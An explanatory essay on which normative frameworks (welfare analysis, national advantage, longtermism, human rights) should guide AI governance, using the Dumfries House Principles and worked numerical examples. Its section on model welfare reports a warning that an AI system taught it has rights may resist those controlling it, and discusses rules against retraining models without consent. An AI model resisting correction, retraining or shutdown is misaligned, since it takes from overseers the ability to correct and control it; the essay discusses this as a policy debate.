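# Which normative frameworks should guide AI governance, and whose interests each one serves

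## What a governance recommendation leaves unsaid

AI governance consists of the laws, norms, institutions and company policies that shape how people build and use artificial intelligence. It includes statutes such as the European Union's AI Act, export controls on advanced chips, technical standards, and the internal rules by which a company decides whether to release a new model. Much of the work in this field consists of recommendations, such as licensing AI systems, publishing test results, or waiting before training the next model. Every recommendation rests partly on claims about how the world works and partly on a view of what would be good, and for whom. Authors usually defend their claims about the world at length, but often don't mention their view of what would be good.

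A normative framework is a connected set of values and rules for judging which policies are better or worse. Examples include utilitarianism, which ranks policies by the total welfare they produce, and human rights law. People often confuse three terms used in discussing such frameworks. A value is something a person considers worth having or protecting, such as privacy or prosperity. A principle is a general statement of how AI should be developed or used, such as "AI should be fair". An interest is something that makes a party better or worse off, whether or not that party says so.

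Interests, values and principles can differ in a single case. A voice actor has an interest in being paid when a company clones her voice, and she is worse off without the payment even if she never hears of the clone. She may still value artistic freedom so highly that she opposes any law against cloning. The company may also print the principle "we respect creators" on its website without changing her situation.

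Allan Dafoe's *AI Governance: A Research Agenda* (2018) divides the field into the technical landscape (what AI systems can do and how fast they improve), AI politics (what governments, firms and publics are likely to do, given what they want) and "ideal governance", the evaluative part, which studies what those parties would choose to build if they could cooperate. Most recommendations draw on all three, and their wording seldom shows which parts are forecasts and which are ideals.

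### One argument, taken apart

Open-weight models are AI models whose parameters anyone can download and run. One argument for a government ban on releasing the most capable ones is that such models could help an amateur make a biological weapon. This argument depends on at least four factual premises.

- A model above some level of capability would give an amateur real help.
- Users can strip the safeguards from a downloaded model, and nobody can recall the copies.
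- A ban would keep such models away from most would-be attackers.
- The ban would cost researchers, small firms and other users something, but less than an attack would.

It also needs three premises about values.

- Removing a small chance of mass death justifies imposing certain, smaller losses on many people.
- The possible victims count wherever they live.
- A government may forbid one person to publish software in order to stop another from misusing it.

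Evidence bears on the factual premises, though the fourth also contains a value judgement, because calling one loss smaller than another requires a common measure. No experiment bears on the last three. Without them the argument supports only a forecast, and a reader who accepts all of it can still reject the ban, for instance because she thinks the state has no right to license publication.

David Hume complained in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1740) that moral writers pass from "is" to "ought" without explaining the step. John Searle argued in *How to Derive "Ought" from "Is"* (1964) that some facts do carry an obligation. In his example, a person who says "I promise to pay you five dollars" thereby ought to pay. The usual reply is that the obligation comes from the rules of promising, which someone has to accept before the words can bind anyone. People often argue in the same way that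 an AI company should do something because it publicly pledged to. Anyone who makes that argument needs both the fact of the pledge and a norm that pledges of that kind are binding.

### The five questions

The value premises in the argument about open-weight models are answers to five general questions that arise for any policy. The answers that a recommendation assumes make up its frame of reference. An example with invented numbers shows how much a recommendation can depend on them. Suppose everyone agrees that the ban would cut the yearly chance of an attack killing one million people by one in a thousand, averting an expected 1,000 deaths a year. They also agree that it would cost users and developers around the world $8 billion a year. At $10 million for each death averted, a figure of the size US regulators have used, the yearly benefit is $10 billion. This exceeds the cost by $2 billion,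 so the ban passes.

Changing only the scope, the set of beings whose interests count, can reverse the result. If a government counts only its own residents, and they make up 5% of the expected victims and bear 25% of the cost, the ban's benefit is $0.5 billion and its cost is $2 billion, so the ban fails.

The measure of benefit is what counts as making someone better off, such as welfare, income, rights or real opportunities. The $10 million figure reflects what people will pay for small reductions in their own risk of dying. If an analyst instead measured the loss by the victims' future earnings, the worldwide average might be $400,000, and the benefit would shrink to $0.4 billion. Victims in rich countries would account for most of that.

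A weighting rule combines gains and losses that fall on different parties. The first calculation added them up, so a dollar lost by a student in Nairobi offset a dollar's worth of safety in Toronto. Someone who thinks deaths in a catastrophe are worse than the same number of scattered deaths might count each catastrophe death twice, and would accept the ban even if it cost $16 billion. Someone else might refuse to impose guaranteed losses on identifiable people for a one-in-a-thousand change in risk, and would reject the ban even if it cost far less.

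The baseline is the situation a policy's results are compared with, and analysts can change a verdict by choosing a different baseline without appearing to take a moral position. The ban looked good compared with doing nothing. Suppose the alternative is instead a law requiring DNA suppliers to screen their orders, which would avert 900 of the same 1,000 deaths for $1 billion. Compared with that law, the ban would avert 100 more deaths, a benefit valued at $1 billion, for an extra $7 billion.

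The decider is the person or body with the authority to settle the other four questions. A national legislature has an electoral reason to adopt the narrow scope, which an international body would find hard to defend. If the companies that sell access to closed models were the decider, they would rule on whether to allow their cheapest competitors.

### Ten principles from Dumfries House

Real documents rarely include the numbers. A recent one is the Dumfries House Principles, ten statements about AI published on 4 December 2026 by the Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that brings together leaders from the United States and Europe. King Charles III convened the talks that led to them in September at Dumfries House, a country house in Ayrshire, Scotland. According to The Next Web's *King Charles to host Huang and Hassabis at private AI summit*, published beforehand, the plan was for about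 30 senior industry figures to attend, and a royal official said the King would not offer his own views. Constantin (2026), in *King Charles's AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI*, reported, however, that he urged his guests at the meeting to keep the technology under human control.

After September, the discussions continued in confidence, with Ditchley as facilitator. The Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) lists Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon among the contributors, along with people from government, academia, civil society and philanthropy. In the announcement, Ditchley presents the principles as values and limits against which "we might judge our choices", and says it does not intend "to prescribe a regulatory system".

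*Tech leaders agree to Dumfries House Principles for AI development* (2026), in the Ghanaian newspaper The New Statesman, lists all ten headings. The list first describes AI as an essential engine of human progress, then recommends prudence with the most advanced systems. Under the principles, AI must serve human beings and the environment, those with power over it should be accountable, and human accountability must hold "where stakes are ultimate". The sixth heading extends the principles to the physical world. The seventh calls for AI that is safe, honest and transparent by design, the eighth for a fair sharing of benefits and burdens, and the last two for fulfilling work and better education for young and disadvantaged people.

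Each heading has some "practical implications" under it that are more specific than the heading itself. Thesis9's *Are the King's 'Machina Carta' AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026) describes them second-hand, from Politico's reporting. One is that people should be able to appeal to a human when AI plays a part in the most consequential decisions in fields such as health, justice, education and security. Another is that children and vulnerable adults need particular protection from manipulation. A third is that data centres that companies build without involving the local community may prove unsustainable, politically as well as environmentally.

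Accounts differ on how firmly the companies committed to the principles. The New Statesman wrote that they "agreed" to them. KBY Technologies' *Dumfries House Principles*, a software vendor's blog post that relies on the newsletter AI Weekly, reported that no firm formally signed and that royal sources spoke only of "voluntary support". The post is a weak source, but its claim is worth checking, because the argument that the companies should now keep their promise works only if they made one.

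### Four ways to share fairly

The eighth heading reads, in full, "The benefits of AI and its burdens should be shared fairly". Hardly anyone would object to it, because "fairly" has several meanings that could not all guide the same decision. In a country of ten million people, a hypothetical data centre earns its owner $100 million a year after ordinary costs and adds $10 million a year to electricity bills in the surrounding county.

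| Reading of "fairly" | What happens to the money | Who gains most |
|---|---|---|
| Compensation for losses | The owner pays the county $10 million and keeps $90 million | The owner; residents end up where they started |
| Reward for contribution | The $100 million goes to those who supplied capital, labour or data; the county bears its higher bills | Shareholders and staff, and also writers and artists if their training data count as a contribution |
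| Equal shares | The county gets its $10 million back, and everyone in the country receives $9 | People with no stake in the company |
| Priority to the worst off | The county gets its $10 million back, and each of the poorest million people receives $90 | The poorest tenth of the country |

The owner cannot keep the $90 million and also hand it out, and a sum divided equally among ten million people cannot all go to the poorest million. So a government that wanted to apply the eighth principle would have to choose an interpretation, and the principle provides no basis for choosing.

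Each reading also needs a scope and a baseline before it yields a figure. Equal shares across the whole world, instead of one country, would give each person about one cent. Compensation depends on what the bills would have been without the data centre. If the county's grid needed replacing anyway, at a cost to residents of $6 million a year, the owner owes them $4 million instead of $10 million. Money also does not capture every burden. Noise, water use and the jobs that AI displaces in other towns would count only under a broader measure of harm, and the people in those towns would count only under a broader scope.

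A fifth reading is that sharing is fair when everybody can use the technology on the same terms. This requires less of companies than most of the other readings. The New Statesman reported that Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said something close to this at the September meeting when he urged the industry to "open it to more people". This reading benefits customers who can pay and the firms that sell to them. It is compatible with compensating the county, but it does nothing for someone who loses a job to the technology and has no use for a subscription.

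### Which questions the document answers

The principles come close to fully specifying whose interests they cover. They include people of any nationality and the environment. *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, quotes the King on opportunities for "the entirety of humanity in harmony with nature". That leaves open whether a river or a species counts for its own sake or because people depend on it. The King's remark that innovation belongs "within the wider systems upon which we all depend" suggests the latter, although his language elsewhere is more reverent. The headings mention neither future generations nor AI systems as possible holders of interests, and Ditchley's announcement expressly sets aside the question of AI's "ultimate form".

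The measure of benefit is a list of goods that includes dignity, fulfilling work, education, safety and honesty. A policy that raised national income while making people's jobs meaningless would do badly by the ninth principle. But the list is unranked, so an employer who could make work either safer or more fulfilling, and not both, couldn't use it to choose.

There is less guidance on how to weight different interests, and the only general rule is to do it "fairly". The tenth heading singles out the young and the disadvantaged, which suggests some priority for people who start with less, though only in education. The fifth, on ultimate stakes, looks more like a limit than a weight, because a requirement that "must hold" cannot be traded against efficiency.

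The document states no baseline, but its first heading arguably implies one. Anyone who calls AI an "essential" engine of progress is judging a world without AI to be worse than a world with it. By that comparison, a pause in development looks like a loss before anyone has counted the benefits of pausing. A campaigner who compared AI's effects with present jobs and electricity bills would see its drawbacks first.

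Who decides is the hardest of the five to find in the text. The appeal to a human settles it for single cases, since a person must be able to review the machine's decision about a patient or a defendant, but it does not settle who writes the rules that the reviewer applies. *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) quotes the King as saying at Buckingham Palace, "The decisions will remain ours". "Ours" might refer to humanity, the public acting through parliaments, or the people in the room. Constantin understood Ditchley to mean that companies and governments would judge their own choices against the principles. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who heads the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, welcomed the text but objected to that arrangement, saying that companies cannot carry on as if they get to decide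 what happens.

The Associated Press paraphrased the fifth principle as requiring that humans always be in control, but its heading refers to accountability, which is a weaker requirement. A hospital director can be accountable for a decision that a machine made without her, because she answers for it afterwards, but she is in control only if she can change the decision beforehand.

### Vague words, missing frames and hidden motives

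"Vague", "biased" and "self-serving" describe separate faults with different remedies, but critics of documents like this one tend to use the words interchangeably.

A principle is vague when competent readers cannot tell what would violate it. KBY Technologies complains that the seventh heading is vague because almost any product can pass as "safe, honest and transparent by design" until someone sets a test. The remedy is a definition or a test. Some defend vagueness because companies, officials and academics may need loose wording to reach agreement, and the King acknowledged that the drafting involved disagreement. Thesis9 adds that a public statement, even a non-binding one, lets campaigners show the gap between what a company endorsed and what it did. Its examples are a product that gives people no way to appeal to a human and manipulative design aimed at children. Both come from the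 practical implications, where the wording is specific. The heading on fair shares would help a campaigner much less, since the company could reply that it had shared fairly by its own standards.

A precisely worded recommendation can still leave its frame unstated. The right of appeal is fairly clear, and an inspector could check whether a hospital offers one. Suppose the hospital uses AI to order its waiting list for surgery. Each appeal takes a doctor's time, and each successful one moves other patients down. The rule leaves open whether those patients count when the hospital decides how generous to make the procedure. It also leaves open whether the benefit is a more accurate list or the respect shown to a person who gets a hearing, and whether the comparison is with the old list, which doctors drew up by hand, or with an AI list that nobody reviews. Two hospitals could answer these questions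 differently and both comply. To make the frame explicit, the people who wrote the rule would have to state their own answers separately, however precisely they worded the rule.

Someone can also state a frame in full and still have an undisclosed reason for choosing it. A company that sells access to closed models might publish the whole case for banning open-weight ones: worldwide scope, $10 million for each death averted, a baseline of no ban, and legislatures as the decision-makers. The ban would also remove the company's cheapest competitors, and that may be why it paid for the analysis. A reader cannot learn this from the frame and needs evidence about funding, lobbying and conduct. Proof of the motive would not refute the argument, because the company's motive does not change the number of deaths, 1,000. It would be a reason to check the figures again, and to ask why the company compared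 the ban with doing nothing when it could have compared it with DNA screening.

AI companies helped draft the Dumfries House Principles, and some readings of the eighth principle would burden them far less than others. That is a reason to examine the drafters' motives, but it is not evidence of what those motives were. Because Ditchley held the talks in confidence, outsiders cannot check the drafting record to see which participant asked for which words or what wording the others rejected.

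## Judging AI policy by its outcomes: welfare, national advantage and future generations

One way to define a phrase such as "shared fairly" is to forecast each policy's results and pick the policy with the best ones, an approach philosophers call consequentialism. Three versions are common in AI governance. Economists add up gains and losses across a population, governments look for advantage over rival countries, and longtermists give most weight to people who may live in the far future. All three could accept the same forecasts and still recommend opposite policies, mostly because they count different people.

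| Question | Welfare and cost-benefit analysis | National advantage | Longtermism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose interests count? | In theory everyone the policy affects; in government practice, mostly residents | Citizens, and allies to a lesser degree | Everyone alive now or later |
| What is a benefit? | Welfare, usually in money terms | Income, military strength and a lead over rivals | Welfare over the whole future, and so above all survival |
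| How do gains and losses combine? | A sum, with or without extra weight for poorer people | A national total; losses abroad matter only if they rebound on the country | A sum in which each outcome counts in proportion to its probability |
| Compared with what? | Events without the policy | A rival taking the lead | The present risk of extinction or permanent collapse |
| Who decides? | Officials and economists, under elected ministers | National governments | No settled answer; in practice researchers, donors and the officials they persuade |

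### Welfare and cost-benefit analysis

In a cost-benefit analysis, economists value every effect of a policy in money. *Cost-Benefit Analysis and Distributional Weights*, a working paper from Duke University's Nicholas Institute, describes the method. The analyst adds up what people who like the policy would pay for it, subtracts what those who don't would accept as compensation, and favours the policy if the total is positive, even if some people end up worse off. The economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks supplied the standard defence in 1939. When the total is positive, the winners could compensate the losers in full and still come out ahead, though their test doesn't require the winners to do so.

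A welfare analysis can start from the same estimates but multiplies each person's gain or loss by a weight before adding them up:

total = (weight₁ × change₁) + (weight₂ × change₂) + …

weight = (reference income / own income)^η

The exponent η (eta) measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value to people as their income rises. At η = 0 everyone has a weight of 1, which gives ordinary cost-benefit analysis. At η = 1 an extra dollar does half as much good for someone with twice the income.

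Suppose a government lets insurers replace their call-centre staff with AI. For every manager or shareholder who earns 100,000 a year and gains 100, one clerk who earns 20,000 loses 60. The unweighted total for each pair is 100 − 60 = 40, so the policy passes. With η = 1 and 100,000 as the reference income, the higher earner's weight is 1 and the clerk's is 100,000 / 20,000 = 5. The total becomes (1 × 100) − (5 × 60) = −200, so the policy fails.

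It fails at any η above about 0.32, so an analyst who gives even modest extra weight to money for poorer people would reject it. Changing the reference income doesn't affect the verdict, because it scales every weight by the same factor. With 20,000 as the reference, the total would be −40 instead of −200.

The unweighted sum favours people with high incomes. Equitable Growth's *Distributional weighting in benefit cost analysis is practical and effective* (2025) explains that the same benefit counts as fewer dollars when it goes to a poorer person, because each dollar is worth more to her. If two parents want an AI tutor for their children equally badly, but one can pay $500 and the other $100, an analyst who adds up the dollars treats the richer parent's wish as five times as important. Leaving out the weights amounts to setting η at zero, which is not a neutral choice.

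In November 2023 the Office of Management and Budget, which sets the rules for US federal cost-benefit analysis, revised its guidance, Circular A-4, to let agencies apply distributional weights. It took the median US income as the reference and set η at 1.4. *Distributional Weights Should Be Dropped from the Draft Circular A-4*, a comment on the draft from the GW Regulatory Studies Center, calculated that a $100 benefit would count as $264 for someone on half the median income and as $38 for someone on twice the median. In January 2025 President Trump ordered the office to revoke the revision and return to its 2003 guidance, under which agencies describe the distribution of effects separately from the total.

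The GW Regulatory Studies Center objected that a formula would replace judgement about particular regulations. Viscusi, in *Why Office of Management and Budget's (OMB) Social Welfare Function*, complains that the guidance moved policy analysis away from efficiency and towards redistribution. The figures above partly support that complaint. A regulation that took $100 from someone on twice the median income and delivered only $15 to someone on half the median would pass, because the $15 counts as about $40 and the $100 as $38. A cash transfer could have delivered much more than $15. Many economists therefore want regulators to maximise the unweighted total and leave its distribution to taxes and benefits.

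That argument is good where taxes and benefits compensate the people who lose. If each manager in the call-centre example paid one clerk 60, the clerks would lose nothing, the managers would keep 40 each, and the policy would pass with or without weights. If nobody pays the clerks, judging the policy by the +40 assumes a transfer that never happened.

Part of the disagreement comes from combining two ideas in one number. Hammitt (2026), in *Judging Social Priority and the Marginal Utility of Income Among Individuals*, separates the effect of income on a person's wellbeing from the social value of improving that person's wellbeing. Evidence can inform estimates of income's effect, although comparing two people's wellbeing is hard, but social value is an ethical judgement. Acland and Greenberg, in *Distributional weighting and welfare/equity tradeoffs*, accordingly separate out "utility-weights",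 which only correct the bias caused by differences in people's ability to pay. Someone who thinks the state owes poorer people no special priority could still accept these weights, because they are meant to measure everyone's gains in the same unit.

Counting people in other countries can change the result more than any plausible change in η. Companies often hire people in poorer countries to label the data used to train AI models. For a labeller who earns 2,000 a year, the weight in the example would be 50, so a loss of 2 to her would cancel the manager's gain of 100. A utilitarian would count her in full, whereas most government analysts leave her out because she lives abroad. Even in a worldwide sum, small gains to many people can outweigh severe harm to a few, which is why human rights lawyers treat rights as limits on such sums.

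### National advantage

Governments usually exclude the foreign labeller from their national AI strategies on purpose. In July 2025, the Trump administration published *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*, with more than 90 federal policy actions. *White House Unveils America's AI Action Plan* (2025) promised "human flourishing, economic competitiveness, and national security for the American people". The plan's goal is to "maintain unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" (quoted in Edwards, 2025, *White House unveils sweeping plan to "win" global AI race through deregulation*). Asia Times reproduces the plan's opening lines, which describe a race that "the United States and its allies" have to win because the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain the economic and military benefits.

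The dominance strategy measures success relative to rivals, unlike a welfare analysis that counts only one country's people. Suppose a treaty on shared safety testing would raise incomes by 3% in the United States and by 5% in China. An economist who counted only Americans' welfare would sign it. An official whose goal is the size of the American lead would refuse, and Americans would lose the 3% gain. The official might reply that a rival with a bigger economy could later threaten Americans' security, a forecast that others can test against evidence. Such evidence would be irrelevant if the lead mattered for its own sake.

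The American plan partly includes people in allied countries, as partners in the race and as customers for exported American AI. It includes people in rival and unaligned countries only as markets or threats. Nor does it guarantee that all Americans will benefit, since the country as a whole can gain while many of its citizens lose. Edwards reported that critics saw the plan as a big favour to the largest technology companies.

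The Chinese government uses more inclusive language. In August 2025 its cabinet, the State Council, issued guidelines for an "AI Plus" initiative to spread AI through industry, science and public services. They call for AI agents and smart devices to reach more than 90% adoption by 2030, and for AI to strongly support China's "socialist modernisation" by 2035. That goal is national, but the guidelines also call AI an "international public good" and promise help to developing countries. *Experts hail world AI conference* (People's Daily Online, 2026), a July report from the state news agency Xinhua, presented the government's annual AI conference in Shanghai as a place for countries to work out how to develop AI "responsibly and inclusively".

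State media show how a government wants other countries to see it, but they are weak evidence of whom its policies serve. Foreign leaders did attend the event in Shanghai. *Who Gets to Write the Rules on AI?* (2026), an article on ChinaTechNews.com, describes heads of state from Cambodia, Kazakhstan and Thailand attending, and argues that China was filling a "void of conscience" left by the American turn to dominance. It also describes walls of computer chips at the expo, made without any American parts. A government can sincerely want to share a technology with poorer countries and also want them to buy its version and adopt its standards.

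No nationality falls outside the scope of a good that benefits humanity. Individuals have a less secure place in it. The *Global AI Governance Action Plan*, which China released at the 2025 conference, lists respect for national sovereignty among its principles, so each government speaks for the people it rules. Someone whose own government uses AI to watch her has no separate standing. Du (2025), in *Toward Responsible and Beneficial AI*, a dissertation on policy documents from 2017 to 2024, calls the Chinese approach state-centric and the American one market-driven. The American label fits the 2025 plan less well, because the plan enlists federal agencies in a national contest and directs them to steer AI funding away from states with burdensome rules. California, Illinois and New York have nonetheless passed laws that make top developers disclose how they test for catastrophic risks, according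 to *Who Gets to Write the Rules on AI?*

Governments can have good reason to favour their own citizens. The philosopher Robert Goodin argued in *What Is So Special about Our Fellow Countrymen?* (1988) that duties to compatriots are general duties to humanity that states divide among themselves, much as a hospital assigns each patient to a particular doctor. A government knows its own residents best and answers to them. But a doctor may not injure another doctor's patients, and when a patient has no doctor, the others have to step in. Goodin's argument therefore supports spending American taxes on retraining American workers, but it gives much less support to keeping other countries behind or ignoring people whose own states can't protect them.

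A second defence is that the world will be better off if a democracy, or a country committed to sharing, reaches the most advanced AI first. This shifts the standard from national to worldwide welfare, so anyone who makes the argument needs evidence about how the winner would treat everyone else. Each side can also use the argument to justify speeding up. *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models such a contest. In the model, teams go faster by skimping on safety, and the winner's level of safety determines the chance of disaster. The danger grows with "enmity", meaning how bad each team considers a rival's victory compared with a disaster. If the model is even roughly right about governments, pursuing dominance can make a country's own citizens less safe. However, the model is a mathematical exercise and doesn't estimate how much risk the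 actual contest adds.

### Longtermism and existential risk

Longtermists hold that a person's welfare matters equally whenever she lives, and that the people who could live in the future vastly outnumber those alive today. An existential catastrophe, one that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects, would deprive all those people of a good life or of any life. A policy that makes such a catastrophe even slightly less likely may therefore have a larger expected benefit (the change in probability multiplied by what is at stake) than any other policy.

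In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom estimated the value of reducing extinction risk. If Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports at least a billion people at a time, it could hold 10^16 human lives of normal length. Lowering the risk of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point (10^−8) is then worth 10^16 × 10^−8 = 10^8 lives, or a hundred million. By the same arithmetic, a policy certain to save a million people this year would be worth a hundredth as much.

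Longtermists see AI as a possible cause of catastrophe. In *The Precipice* (2020), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI within a century at one in ten. That figure is a considered judgement, since there are no past cases to calculate it from. Longtermists tend to recommend safety research, strict testing and sometimes a pause in development, and to accept high costs for them.

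Economists usually discount future benefits, which would all but defeat the longtermist argument. At a rate of 1% a year, one life today counts as much as about 21,000 lives a thousand years from now. Longtermists answer that discounting makes sense for money, which can earn interest, but that valuing a person less because of her date of birth is arbitrary. The economist Frank Ramsey had already called the practice "ethically indefensible" in 1928. The disagreement over people who would never exist is harder to resolve. Some philosophers hold that an outcome can be bad only if it is bad for somebody, and that failing to be born is not bad for anybody. On that view, Bostrom's 10^16 lives largely don't count, and the remaining harm of extinction is to the people alive when it happens.

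In *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023), David Thorstad accepts longtermists' values but disputes their arithmetic. If the risk of extinction is 20% in every century, humanity can expect to survive four more centuries on average. Removing this century's risk completely raises that average to five, a gain of one century. To claim astronomical benefits, a longtermist has to show that the risk will fall close to zero after a dangerous period and stay there. Some argue that it will, for instance because a well-designed superintelligent AI could guard against later threats, but that forecast is much more ambitious than the claim that AI is dangerous now.

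Other critics object that the framework harms people alive today. In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres group longtermism with transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism and effective altruism. The acronym combines the initials of all seven movements, which they trace to twentieth-century eugenics. They argue that wealthy supporters of these ideas are funding a race to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most things a person can. They say the race exploits workers and harms marginalised groups, while talk of saving humanity protects it from scrutiny.

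Part of this objection follows from Bostrom's numbers. Longtermists can agree that it is wrong for AI companies to underpay and mistreat a million data labellers. But if a tiny reduction in risk saves a hundred million expected lives, that mistreatment could never decide a policy. A present harm could do so only if it also affected the odds of survival.

There is some evidence that longtermism suits its wealthy funders. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who has paid for much research on existential risk, led the first large investment in Anthropic. The foundation of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, granted OpenAI $30 million in 2017. A philosophy that ranks AI as the most important problem and taxing large fortunes as a minor one is convenient for donors like these. But many longtermists want a long pause in AI development, which would reduce the value of the donors' AI shares.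 The seven-part label also covers both people who want to build superintelligence as fast as possible and people who want to outlaw it, so whether it applies to someone predicts little about the policy they support. The movements' origins and funding are also not evidence of how likely extinction is.

The most effective reply to the charge of neglecting the present is that extinction would kill everyone now alive, including the data labellers. Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* (2023) that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies governments spending far more on prevention than they do. A rough version of the calculation counts only Americans alive today. If a set of measures cut the risk of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point, it would avert 340,000 expected deaths among 340 million people. At $10 million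 per death averted, the benefit would be $3.4 trillion.

This reply works well for inexpensive precautions, but the interests of living and future people diverge when the precaution is delay. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would prevent all of those deaths, which is a very generous assumption, a one-year delay would mean the deaths of about 0.75% of the 8 billion people alive. Someone who counted only living people should then accept the delay only if it cut the risk of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points. If they also counted 10^16 future lives, a cut of less than a millionth of a percentage point would be enough. Counting only living people most benefits the old and the sick, many of whom would die during a delay. Delay serves the young better, and people not yet born better still.

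### Whether AI systems have interests

All three frameworks assume that only humans, or at least only living beings, count. A new rule from Anthropic raises the possibility that AI models might count too. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), in force since 12 November, prohibits "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" toward its Claude models. CBS News' *Anthropic bars "abusive or cruel" behavior toward its Claude AI model* (2026) reports that the rule covers only extreme cases in which users are repeatedly cruel "with no discernible purpose". Ordinary frustration, dark fiction and testing remain allowed. Anthropic enforces the rule mainly through Claude's ability to end a conversation.

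The rule does not settle whether Claude has interests. The Express Tribune's *Anthropic bans 'cruel' behaviour against its Claude AI* (2026) notes that the policy never explicitly mentions "model welfare", the idea that AI systems might deserve protection for their own sake, although Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in February that "We don't know if the models are conscious". Someone certain that AI models are not conscious could still support the rule for people's sake. Immanuel Kant defended kindness to animals on similar grounds, arguing that a man who is cruel to them becomes hard in his dealings with people. Jackson Stakeman, a manager at an AI services firm, told AFP something similar when he called AI systems a mirror of what people put into them.

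Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, rejects this whole line of thought. *A warning about 'model welfare'* (Suleyman, 2026), published three weeks before the new rule, argues that AI systems "do not feel, experience, or suffer". His main target is the constitution Anthropic uses to train Claude, in which the company writes, "We are not sure whether Claude is a moral patient", meaning a being whose interests matter for its own sake. Suleyman considers the reasoning circular because Anthropic trains Claude on a text that expresses uncertainty about its inner life, and users then take Claude's statements of the same uncertainty as a sign that it may have one. He adds that consciousness probably depends on biology, since it seems to have evolved to keep bodies alive.

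The point about circularity is sound but limited. A model's reports about its feelings are poor evidence when its makers trained it on how to discuss them. For the same reason, denials from a model trained to deny having feelings would be no evidence that it had none. The biological theory has serious scientific support, but many researchers think that the right kind of information processing would be enough for consciousness in any material. Suleyman concedes that the science of consciousness "is not settled", which is hard to reconcile with the flat statement that AIs are not conscious.

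His other argument is about human safety. He warns that a system that has learned to think of itself as having rights may resist the people who try to control it. By December he was calling the protection of model welfare "very dangerous". TechSpot's *Anthropic wants to protect its AI's feelings* (2026) reports that when an interviewer asked whether Microsoft would ever follow Anthropic's approach, he answered, "Not while I'm around." This warning does not depend on whether AI systems are conscious. A conscious model that demanded rights might still endanger humans, but keeping it under control would then harm the model, and someone would have to weigh that harm against human safety. Suleyman avoids that decision only because he is sure that AI systems are not conscious.

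People who are less sure face the longtermists' problem with small probabilities and huge numbers. If there were a 1% chance that each running copy of a model could suffer, and a hundred million copies were running, the expected number of sufferers would be a million. Nobody knows the right probability, or whether a hundred million copies should count as that many beings or as one. This uncertainty hardly matters for a rule that stops a few users from tormenting a chatbot for no reason, because even a slight chance of suffering could justify such a small burden on other people. A rule against deleting models, or against retraining them without their consent, would burden people much more and might leave them unable to correct a dangerous system. Suleyman fears that a company which trains its models to expect the minor protections will find it harder to refuse the more burdensome ones.

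## Judging AI policy by rights, justice and freedom from domination

Four frameworks for judging policies give each person claims that a larger total benefit cannot simply override. They suit anyone who doubts that small gains to many people can make up for a severe loss to a few. Human rights lawyers work from a list of protections that governments may restrict only for good reason. Followers of the philosopher John Rawls judge a society's institutions by how its worst-off members fare. Supporters of the capability approach look at what each person can actually do with her life. Republicans, in the philosophical sense, object to anyone holding unchecked power over anyone else.

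| Question | Human rights | Rawlsian justice | Capabilities | Non-domination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whose interests count? | Every person, mostly through claims on the state that governs her | Members of one society; for some later Rawlsians, everyone | Every person; for Martha Nussbaum, animals too | Everyone who lives under another's power |
| What is a benefit? | Secure enjoyment of the listed rights | Liberties, opportunities, income and the basis for self-respect | Real opportunities, such as being able to learn or move about | Protection from unchecked power and a share in making the rules |
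| How do gains and losses combine? | A restriction must pass a test, and a few rights allow none | Liberties come first, then fair opportunity, then the position of the worst off | Everyone reaches a minimum first (Nussbaum), or public debate sets the weights (Amartya Sen) | Prosperity does not make up for domination |
| Compared with what? | No interference, and less intrusive ways to reach the same goal | Other workable ways to organise society | A minimum level of each capability | Arrangements in which people can contest decisions |
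| Who decides? | Legislatures and courts, under treaties | Imaginary people who do not know their own position | Philosophers or the public, depending on the author | The people who have to live with the rules |

### The test for restricting a right

A few rights, such as freedom from torture, are absolute. Governments may restrict most others, including privacy and free expression, if they can justify it, and European courts check the justification in four steps. Suppose a city's police want cameras in a railway station to compare every passing face with a watchlist of wanted people. The cameras would interfere with the privacy of everyone who walks by, so the police would have to justify the scheme at each step.

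Legality requires a published law that limits what officers may do. Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, sued South Wales Police after walking past its cameras in Cardiff. In 2020 the Court of Appeal of England and Wales ruled in his favour on this point because officers had too much freedom to choose whom to put on the watchlist and where to place the cameras.

The scheme also needs a legitimate aim, such as preventing crime. Police can nearly always name one, so this requirement seldom stops a policy, though it would rule out scanning faces only to embarrass the government's critics. Necessity is harder to show, because the police have to explain why a less intrusive measure would not work nearly as well. If officers with photographs at the ticket gates would catch nearly as many wanted people, the scheme does not meet the necessity requirement.

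A judge applying proportionality weighs what the scheme achieves against the harm it does. On a hypothetical day, 100,000 people pass through the station, and five of them are on the watchlist. The software spots four of the five. It also wrongly flags one in 500 of the 20,000 Black passengers and one in 2,000 of the other 80,000, which makes 40 false alerts in each group. Four of the day's 84 alerts are correct, and half of the false ones flag Black passengers, who are a fifth of all passengers. A judge might accept these errors if the scheme is meant to stop a bombing, but not if it is meant to catch people with unpaid fines.

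This last step resembles cost-benefit analysis, but a scheme without a proper legal basis is unlawful however many criminals it catches. The police also bear the legal burden of justifying the scheme to the passengers, whereas an economist starts with no presumption either way. Judges also resist adding up small harms. In the Bridges case, the court treated balancing as a matter of judgement, not arithmetic, so it refused to multiply the effect on Bridges' privacy, which it thought negligible, by the number of people the cameras had scanned.

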